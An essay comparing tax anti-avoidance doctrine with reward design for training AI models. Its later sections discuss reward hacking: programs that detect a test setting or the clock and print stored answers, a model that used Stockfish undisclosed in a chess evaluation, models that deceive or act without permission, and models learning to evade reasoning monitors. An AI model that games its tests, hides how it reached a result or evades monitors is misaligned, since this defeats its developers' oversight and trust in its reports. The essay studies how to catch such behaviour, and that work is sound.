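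The argument for literal reading is strongest where the law itself bases tax results on a choice of form, such as funding a subsidiary with a loan or with shares. The documents may be the only thing that determines which one the transaction "really" is. Literal reading also leaves bad statutes for the legislature to fix, and the legislature can consult people, publish a text and apply it to everyone equally.

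The argument is much less convincing for a paper loss like the one in *Ramsay*. The word "loss" has a meaning outside tax law, and the buyer of that scheme had lost nothing. Closing the loophole is also slower and costlier than literalists suggest. On the figures above, a legislature that takes two years over each patch loses £1 billion, and it can't get the money back without legislating retrospectively, which people who value certainty tend to dislike even more.

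Choi, in *The substantive canons of tax law*, agrees with the literalists that anti-abuse doctrines have a problem, because judges traditionally weigh the facts of the taxpayer's case and ignore the statute. But he would turn the doctrines into presumptions about how to read a statute, which its text or purpose can rebut. Suppose a credit for solar panels is so generous that people install panels that would lose money without it. A court that tested for economic profit could deny the credit for all of them. Under Choi's approach, a court could start by presuming that Congress doesn't reward unprofitable transactions, then drop the presumption because the credit was meant to encourage unprofitable panels.

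### The rule-of-law objection

Isenbergh's complaint is about judges who lack authority. A stronger objection, which applies even when the legislature has given them that authority, is that people should be able to know the law before they act. Prebble and Prebble defend GAARs in *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance* but concede that they breach this principle.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished a law's core, where it clearly applies, from a "penumbra" of doubtful cases. Prebble and Prebble say that a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) is arguably nothing but penumbra, so they reject the reply that all laws are vague at the edges. Legislators enact a GAAR because they can't foresee the schemes it will have to stop. If they could, they would write specific rules.

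Philosophers have given several reasons why this kind of uncertainty is bad. John Rawls argued that people who don't know the limits of their legal rights don't know the limits of their freedom. Friedrich Hayek thought that a law coerces people who can't foresee it, because they can't choose whether to become subject to it. Joseph Raz thought that encouraging people to plan and then frustrating their plans insults human dignity. Prebble and Prebble think Raz's objection applies quite well to GAARs, since detailed tax law practically invites people to plan around it.

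The most alarming comparison for a general anti-avoidance rule is a 1935 decree in the Free City of Danzig, modelled on the criminal law of Nazi Germany. The decree let courts punish acts that deserved punishment according to "sound popular feeling". Both describe the forbidden conduct in general terms and leave officials to decide afterwards what it includes.

One reply is that certainty matters most when people may go to prison, whereas a GAAR usually only makes them pay tax that others in the same economic position already pay. This argument was more persuasive when Prebble and Prebble wrote in 2011. Britain has since added a penalty of up to 60% to its GAAR and Canada one of 25%, and a taxpayer facing either penalty has a better claim to fair warning.

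They also reply that the people caught by GAARs almost always know they are doing aggressive tax planning. Opponents say that fear of the rule also stops businesses from making legitimate deals. One of the two writers has often asked at meetings of tax professionals for an example of a reasonable transaction that a client dropped for this reason, and nobody has given one. That is mildly reassuring, but the survey was informal, advisers have to keep their clients' affairs confidential, and a company that chooses a safer structure at the start may not think it dropped anything.

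Prebble and Prebble then raise a difficulty for their own side. Hayek would object that the harm avoidance does can't justify putting up with some legal uncertainty, because the rule of law is worth having only if governments respect it when it is inconvenient. They accept that a cost-benefit calculation can't fully meet this objection, and they rely instead on what makes avoidance unusual. Unlike a burglar, who just breaks the law, a tax avoider uses the formality that makes the law predictable to defeat the law's purpose. The avoider is therefore poorly placed to demand more formality as protection.

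That is a good answer to the buyer of a circular loss scheme. It helps less with a company that doesn't know whether its arrangements count as avoidance, because it assumes that somebody has already identified the avoiders. The practical remedy for that company is to make the standard easier to predict.

New Zealand has tried this in two ways, with mixed results. Its tax commissioner has published several statements on how the general rule applies, but some of the examples were wrong or at least doubtful, and some taxpayers relied on them to support untenable positions. The commissioner also gives binding rulings on planned transactions. Most, if not all, of the avoidance rulings have been private, so a few specialists learn roughly what the authority accepts while other advisers don't. Prebble and Prebble question whether officials should issue such guidance, because they think a GAAR works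 only if it stays vague.

But vagueness can also make a rule unusable. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller argued that unclear laws fail because nobody can follow them. With GAARs, the people confused are usually judges. Australia's section 260 failed because the courts could not decide what such a broad provision meant. Germany's version of the Danzig decree led to very few prosecutions because even compliant judges found it too vague to use.

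### Removing the distinction that makes schemes pay

Edward Troup thought the argument about rules and standards missed the cause of tax avoidance. In a 1999 article quoted at length by Seely, he called avoidance "a normal market reaction". A business can spend money on increasing sales or on reducing tax, and it will choose whichever it expects to bring the better return. Governments had responded with ever more complex rules, which gave tax planners more provisions to exploit. Troup wanted them to lower the return on planning with a simpler system that had fewer reliefs, exemptions and sudden jumps in tax.

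Some years before he became one of the most senior officials at HMRC, he had no faith in a general rule. A ban on frustrating Parliament's intention does not define that intention, and he feared that officials would end up deciding what it was.

A British land case described by Prebble and Prebble shows what he meant by a sudden jump. A tax on development gains applied only to sales with a gain above £50,000. Bowater, which was selling land for more than £250,000, first sold one-fifth shares in it to five companies in its own group for £36,000 each. The five then sold their shares to the real buyer for £50,000 each, a gain of only £14,000 per company. Nobody had divided the land itself. In 1988 the House of Lords accepted the transactions as genuine, and Bowater escaped the tax.

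A specific rule could add together sales by companies in the same group, and a general rule could ignore the five intermediate owners. But without the £50,000 threshold, nobody would have had a reason to involve those owners. To remove the threshold, however, Parliament would have had to tax the people with small gains whom it exempted.

The United States tried something close to Troup's remedy in 1986. In the 1970s and early 1980s, promoters had sold tens of thousands of doctors, dentists and other professionals shares in property, film and other ventures that produced large early deductions. Congress cut the top rate of income tax from 50% to 28% and taxed capital gains at the same rate as other income. It also stopped investors from reducing their taxable salaries with losses from ventures they took no part in.

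The rate cut alone made shelters much less attractive, because a $100 paper loss now saved $28 in tax instead of $50. With a $15 fee, a buyer should now refuse a shelter if its chance of defeat was above about 46%, down from 70%. The market for these shelters shrank dramatically, although the rule on losses, a specific anti-avoidance rule, probably caused much of the decline. During the 1990s Congress again taxed capital gains at lower rates than other income, and a second wave of shelters followed, including Son of BOSS. Many of those shelters relied on other features of the law, so the rates can't be the whole explanation.

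New Zealand also removed nearly all its tax preferences in the 1980s. These included incentives that had encouraged farmers to turn land into pasture even where doing so lost money for the country as a whole. Prebble and Prebble say that hardly any economist or tax specialist disagrees with the reform. But preferences began to return from 2001, largely for political reasons, and governments found them hard to remove. New Zealand kept its general anti-avoidance rule throughout. A tax system can't eliminate every distinction, because it still has to separate one taxpayer from another and one year from the next.

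Redesign stopped Germany's "cum-ex" share trades after a patch had failed. When a German company paid a dividend, it withheld tax, and certain shareholders could reclaim that tax with a certificate from their bank. The trades produced two certificates for one payment of tax.

Suppose a company declares a dividend of €100 and withholds €25 in tax. The shareholder receives €75 and a tax certificate for €25. Just before the dividend, a trader sells the same number of shares without yet owning any, and delivers them just after it. Because the buyer paid for shares with the dividend included, the seller also pays the buyer €75 in compensation. The buyer's bank can't tell this payment from a real dividend, so it issues a second certificate for €25. The state has collected €25 and refunds €50, and the traders share the difference.

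From 2007 Germany required the seller's bank to withhold tax on the compensation payment, so that the state collected a second €25 to match the second certificate. But the requirement applied only to banks in Germany, so traders could sell through a foreign bank, and the double refunds continued.

From 2012, the government made the bank that held these shares for the investor, rather than the company, responsible for withholding the tax. The bank withheld it when it paid out the money and also issued the certificate, so each certificate was tied to tax that the bank itself had withheld, wherever the seller's bank was. Germany had a general anti-avoidance rule all along, but it had not stopped the trades. In 2021 the country's highest criminal court held that such trades were criminal tax evasion.

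The 2012 redesign did not end a related trade known as "cum-cum". A foreign investor who could not reclaim all the tax lent shares to a German bank over the dividend date. The bank reclaimed the tax, and the two shared the money. This trade depended on the different treatment of German and foreign shareholders, which the redesign had not changed. In 2016 Germany added a patch requiring a minimum holding period.

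### Do general rules raise the tax that people pay?

The case for a GAAR depends on whether it changes how much tax people pay, and court records provide little evidence of this. *Factors that limit the efficacy of general anti-avoidance rules in income tax legislation* (Kujinga, 2014) compares South Africa, Australia and Canada, mainly using statutes and case outcomes.

South Africa's experience resembles Australia's. Its first general rule, from 1941, covered any transaction with a purpose of avoiding tax. The authorities used it in only one major case, which they lost because the court read the rule narrowly. A later version also required some abnormality in the transaction, and the authorities lost about half the major cases under it. The government replaced that version in 2006, calling it an inconsistent and sometimes ineffective deterrent. By 2014 the new rule had produced no case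 law.

An absence of cases could mean that the rule deterred everyone from avoidance, or that officials were afraid to use it. Losses are also ambiguous, because an authority that tests the limits will lose more often than one that brings only easy cases, but may deter more avoidance. Kujinga quotes a 2001 review by the tax scholar Cooper, who found that GAARs had sometimes caught transactions nobody meant them to catch and had missed some obvious targets. Cooper thought that, on balance, they had fulfilled neither the worst fears of tax advisers nor the hopes of tax authorities. Prebble and Prebble are more positive, and say that most countries with a GAAR find it reasonably effective.

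To measure the effect on revenue, a researcher would need to compare taxpayers affected by a new rule with similar taxpayers who were not. Suppose companies paid 22% of their profits in tax before a GAAR and 24% afterwards, while similar companies in a country without one went from 22% to 23%. The GAAR's apparent effect is the difference between the two increases, which is one percentage point. Even that would be too high if the first country had hired more tax inspectors at the same time.

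This comparison is usually hard to make because governments tend to introduce a general rule along with other measures. Canada introduced its rule as part of a wider tax reform. The United States combined its 2010 test with a strict penalty, and Britain began demanding disputed tax up front a year after its rule took effect. If revenue rises after such a package, the general rule might account for much of the increase or almost none of it. Companies can also pay a smaller share of their profits in tax because they use a relief as the legislature intended, so a study that counted every low tax bill as avoidance would overstate how much avoidance there was.

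## What carries over from tax law to grading, and what does not

Nobody can rerun a country's tax history without its general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), but a developer can train the same model twice with different graders and compare the results. Developers therefore don't need tax law to find out which grader works better on a given task. They can still learn from it how rules and judgment tend to fail, as long as the causes of those failures are also present in training. Several writers have compared the two fields and drawn different lessons.

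### Who has compared law with reward design

Schneier describes tax avoidance in terms of computer security. A loophole is a vulnerability, an avoidance strategy is an exploit, and the tax lawyers and accountants who search the tax code for flaws are hackers. He predicted that machine-learning systems would find exploits too, because the rules are their only constraint and nobody can specify a system's goals completely. His example is Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to detect an emissions test and switch on the pollution controls only during the test. A program that recognises its five test lists and prints stored answers does much the same. Schneier favours the software industry's remedy of looking for bugs before release and patching quickly afterwards, but he doesn't discuss GAARs.

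Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, compare an AI system's reward to a contract in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). No contract covers everything, because the parties can't foresee every event. Suppose a warehouse pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and somebody leaves a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows what her employer would want and what other people would think if she broke it. A robot with the same reward and none of that knowledge has no reason to avoid the vase. On this view, writing rewards more carefully will never be enough, and developers need a substitute for the courts and customs that supply a contract's missing terms. A judgment-based grader is one possible substitute.

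Liu and colleagues call regulations structurally similar to reward functions, because both set measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions while leaving much of their purpose unstated. But for their simulated regulator, they chose a grading method much closer to rules, in which Gemini only applied instructions they had fixed in advance. They thought that having people or a language model judge the consequences of each plan directly would produce inconsistent rewards.

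Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, its family of AI models, describes how the model should behave rather than how a grader should score it. The nearest equivalent in tax would be bringing up citizens who don't want to avoid tax, which goes beyond the aim of any GAAR. The constitution generally favors good judgment over strict rules, because rules fail in situations their authors didn't foresee. It keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create weapons that could kill large numbers of people, for cases where predictability matters more than flexibility. Anthropic's choice between rules and judgment depends more on how bad a mistake would be than on how often a question comes up, which is the main factor in Kaplow's choice between a rule and a standard.

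### Correcting mistakes afterwards

In the flat-swapping example, the families kept the 19.2 million in tax they had avoided because the new rule did not apply retroactively. Dawn Primarolo's threat to backdate British legislation caused an uproar. A developer has much more freedom to act retroactively, because she can save copies of a model during training and return to one of them.

Suppose a model first earns rewards from an exploit at step 50 of a training run, and the developer notices at step 200. She patches the grader, goes back to the copy of the model saved at step 40 and trains again. She loses 160 steps of training, but the finished model has never earned a reward from the exploit. She can also regrade the old answers, though this doesn't affect any model until she trains one on the corrected grades.

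OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale in September 2026. The newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes reports that the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed more deception and a tendency to act without the user's permission. OpenAI hoped to start further reinforcement learning from the same base model.

This difference favours patching. Patching tax loopholes one by one is costly mainly because of the tax lost before each patch, and a developer who can go back to a saved copy of her model avoids most of the equivalent loss. But she has to notice the exploit first, and going back doesn't undo everything. The bad model may already have written training data for other models or graded their answers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI's training guidelines therefore ask developers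 to track every such use of a misaligned model. Going back also can't reverse what a model did outside its training environment, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

A developer may be able to remove what a model learned from cheating. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this. When a monitor detects a hack, the developer leaves the reward unchanged but lets training on that attempt change only a separate set of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The developer deletes this set after training. In the paper's experiments, the deletion could also prevent hacks that the monitor had missed. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors, so the method may not work as well on large models. Tax authorities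 have no equivalent, because banning a scheme doesn't remove a promoter's knowledge of how it worked.

### Fair warning

The rule-of-law objection to GAARs rests on people's dignity and freedom, and a model in training probably has no similar claim to know the rules in advance. A low reward doesn't take its money or disrupt plans it made in reliance on the rules. Some philosophers think AI systems may have interests that matter morally, but even if so, it isn't clear that unpredictable grading would harm those interests.

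Without this objection, the case for judgment is much stronger in training than in tax. A developer can use a grader whose criteria the model never sees, while a secret tax law would be intolerable. She can also change the criteria during a training run without consulting anyone.

A developer has a practical reason to want consistent grades. Suppose a model gives two equally good answers, one short and one long, and the grader accepts only the long one. Training then makes long answers slightly more likely. If the grader's next mistake is as likely to favour a short answer as a long one, the effects tend to cancel out, and the main harm is slower learning. If its mistakes usually favour long answers, the model learns to write long answers. A taxpayer has reason to complain about both random and systematic inconsistency, but a developer should worry much more about the systematic kind.

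### Thousands of decisions and no appeal

HMRC had published 19 opinions from the GAAR Advisory Panel by June 2022, nine years after the British rule took effect. By comparison, the grader made 76,800 decisions in a single run when Lyu and colleagues trained their small model for 300 steps with 256 answers per step.

On Kaplow's theory, such a large number of cases should favour a rule, but a language model's judgment also costs far less than a panel's. In the earlier example, where drafting a rule cost an extra 100, the rule became cheaper after 50 cases. If an automated judge adds only 0.001 per answer, the rule becomes cheaper only after 100,000 answers. Judgment would still cost less for a run of 76,800 answers, but not for a run of millions. A patch is therefore worth writing for an exploit that keeps appearing, but probably not for one that appears only twice.

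A grader's verdict costs much less than a tax court's, but it also gets much less scrutiny. The government can appeal if a court wrongly accepts a scheme, and several judges will read the arguments again. Nobody appeals when a grader wrongly accepts an answer, and training makes similar answers more likely. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, each exploited pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before the researchers counted it as exploited. A single wrong verdict therefore does little damage, but a grader that keeps making the same mistake has a loophole in the tax lawyer's sense, even if its instructions are as broad as a GAAR.

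Courts can spread mistakes too. After *Cridland*, students with no interest in farming could rely on a High Court decision, and Parliament took four years to replace section 260. But a model can exploit a grader's mistake within a single training run, so a general instruction to the grader protects training less than a well-enforced GAAR protects the tax system.

Developers can partly replace appeals by checking a sample of accepted answers with a stronger grader. If 2% of accepted answers use an exploit, a sample of 200 should contain about four of them. OpenAI's guidelines also provide for a challenge to the training run as a whole. Someone from another team must write a "dissent report" looking for holes in the argument that the run is safe, and the training team must respond, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. This could expose a bad choice of grader, but it would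 not correct individual grades.

### Penalties that nobody weighs in advance

A taxpayer can read about a penalty, estimate the chance of paying it and decide not to buy a tax avoidance scheme. A model trained by reinforcement learning changes only through the rewards it receives, so the penalty for an exploit has no effect on it unless the exploit occurs during training.

A loophole in a grader can also go unused. Lyu and colleagues ran a model that they had not taught any bad patterns against a grader that accepted a lone bracket on 63% of the problems. The model produced any of the patterns in only 5 of its 76,800 answers and did not go on to exploit the grader. A tax loophole that worked 63% of the time would probably not stay unused for long once a promoter noticed it.

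Suppose a model cheats five times in each training step and a monitor catches one cheat in a hundred. The monitor will catch the first one after about 20 steps, when the model has already earned rewards for roughly 99 others. A penalty of several hundred times the tax at stake might deter a taxpayer facing the same 1% risk. But when training a model, an extremely large penalty on one cheat in a hundred is a poor substitute for catching more of them, and it may make training unstable. This is a reason to patch known exploits, since a fixed check can catch them every time. Heavier penalties also did little in the simulated-regulator study, though this was partly because of how it calculated rewards.

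The contrast with taxpayers isn't complete, because a language model can write about a possible penalty before it acts. OpenAI has published the reasoning of an experimental model told not to use code. The model wrote that "there is no penalty for using code", then that its use of code would be visible and it had better comply. Earlier training presumably produced this concern with detection. A written warning might therefore deter some models from an exploit they have never tried, but developers would have to test this for each model.

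### Should the grader read the model's reasoning?

Under Australia's Part IVA, judges infer a taxpayer's purpose from objective facts, regardless of what he says he intended. AI developers often have what looks like direct evidence of a model's purpose, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning includes a plan to copy the solution instead of fixing the bug, a grader has little need to infer the purpose from the circumstances.

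OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, nevertheless advises against showing this reasoning to automated graders. The aim is to keep models from learning to evade the people and programs that monitor their reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. IT之家 reports that OpenAI had begun to put the guidelines into practice.

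Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task. Four are honest but fail the tests. The other four cheat and pass, and in two of these the model's reasoning mentions the cheating. If the grader reads the reasoning and gives those two attempts no reward, only the two silent cheats are rewarded, so training makes silent cheating more likely. If the grader sees only the code and misses all four cheats, training still reinforces cheating, but a separate monitor can easily spot the two cheats mentioned in the reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also says that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

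Australian judges and OpenAI both keep a party's own account out of the decision. The judges distrust the taxpayer's account because he already has an interest in the outcome, whereas OpenAI wants to avoid giving the model's reasoning a similar bias. The American advice to record business reasons before an audit carries the same risk, because companies may improve only their memos.

Even reasoning that no grader has scored can mislead. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked simulated records of another breaking its instructions. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain why the model missed more with the reasoning, and the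 institute warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. Exame also mentions studies in which reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems, so the British result is a reason to test a monitor both with and without the reasoning rather than to discard it.

A grader can still learn a lot from the equivalent of tax law's objective evidence. It can check which files the model opened, what it changed, whether the program works on new inputs, and whether any step has no purpose except to pass the tests. A separate monitor can read the model's reasoning, as long as its verdict doesn't become part of the reward. If the monitor reports cheating, the developer can fix the training environment or the grader. A judgment-based grader is therefore limited on its own, because some of the best evidence of cheating has to go to the developer through the monitor, and the developer will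 often respond with a patch.

### A record of the purpose

A judge who asks whether a transaction defeats the purpose of a law has a lot of evidence about that purpose. In *Deans Knight*, the majority could cite the structure of the tax act, its exceptions and a minister's speech from 1963. A grader may have much less to go on, because a training task may consist of two sentences and a set of tests, written by someone who never considered the trick the model has found.

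Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, describes an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was given a chess game to play and told that the test would measure "your ability" to beat the best chess programs. Astra's computer had Stockfish, a powerful chess program, on it. Astra used Stockfish in all 20 attempts, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned it in its final output. Hoang thought this might not be cheating, since developers train such models to use tools and the instructions did not exclude them.

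He then defined the model's own ability as what it could work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. Astra didn't use Stockfish in any of the next five attempts. Even with only five attempts, the drop from 20 out of 20 is too large to be plausibly due to chance. It doesn't prove that Astra had misunderstood the first instructions, because the definition also made it clear that the tester cared about outside help. Astra also didn't mention Stockfish in the first 20 games, which is at least a little suspicious.

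A grader would have faced the same ambiguity. Judges given the original instructions could reasonably disagree about whether using Stockfish was a hack or good use of the available tools, but they should agree once they have the definition. When nobody has recorded a task's purpose, a specific check is therefore often safer than a judge who has to guess it.

Developers can clarify a rule's purpose more easily than courts can. The judges in *Alta Energy* had to infer what two governments wanted from a treaty signed years earlier. A developer can usually ask the person who wrote the task, or write a sentence such as "the program must sort any list of numbers, not only those in the tests", and give it to the grader. The sentence won't settle every borderline case, but writing it takes far less work than passing an act of Parliament.

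### One exploit from first sighting to written rule

A developer can combine the two approaches by using a judge to handle new exploits and adding fixed checks for those that recur. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar sequence for failures that were not reward hacks. During limited internal use, a long-running model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

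An invented training run shows how this could work for a coding exploit. The model must write programs that solve maths problems quickly, and each task comes with a sentence saying the program must work on any valid input. Fixed tests run first. If a program passes, a judge examines the task, its stated purpose, the code and a log of the model's actions, but not the model's reasoning. The program earns a reward only if the judge accepts it. A separate monitor reads the reasoning and reports to the developer.

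At step 120, the judge reviews a program that prints stored answers if it finds a setting called TEST_MODE, which exists only on the computer that runs the tests. No rule mentions this trick, but the judge rejects the program because it defeats the stated purpose. Like a GAAR, the judge can act against the first user it catches using a scheme.

The developer now searches all 30,720 answers so far for programs that read this setting, and finds 40. Three people review them and decide that 37 are hacks and three are legitimate programs that use the setting only to switch off progress messages. The judge had wrongly accepted six of the hacks.

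Six undeserved rewards are far fewer than the 234 or more that preceded exploitation in the study by Lyu and colleagues. The number might differ for another model, but the developer decides to continue from the current version and watch how often the trick appears. If the judge had accepted 400 hacks, she would have returned to a copy saved before they became common.

She then has to write the rule. A ban on the word TEST_MODE would reject the three honest programs, and the model could get around it by looking for another sign of a test, such as a folder name. But the hacks all give different answers when they detect a test. The developer runs every program a second time on a computer without the setting and with the folders renamed, and rejects any program whose answers change. All 37 hacks fail this check and all three honest programs pass, so she adds it to the fixed tests.

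The developer keeps the judge because the check covers only those signs of testing that she has thought of. At step 190, the judge rejects a program that reads the clock to tell whether it is being tested, since the tests always run at midnight. The reviewers confirm that this is a hack, and the developer sets the second computer's clock to noon. She doesn't need to write another rule, because the existing one already rejects any program whose answers change on the second computer.
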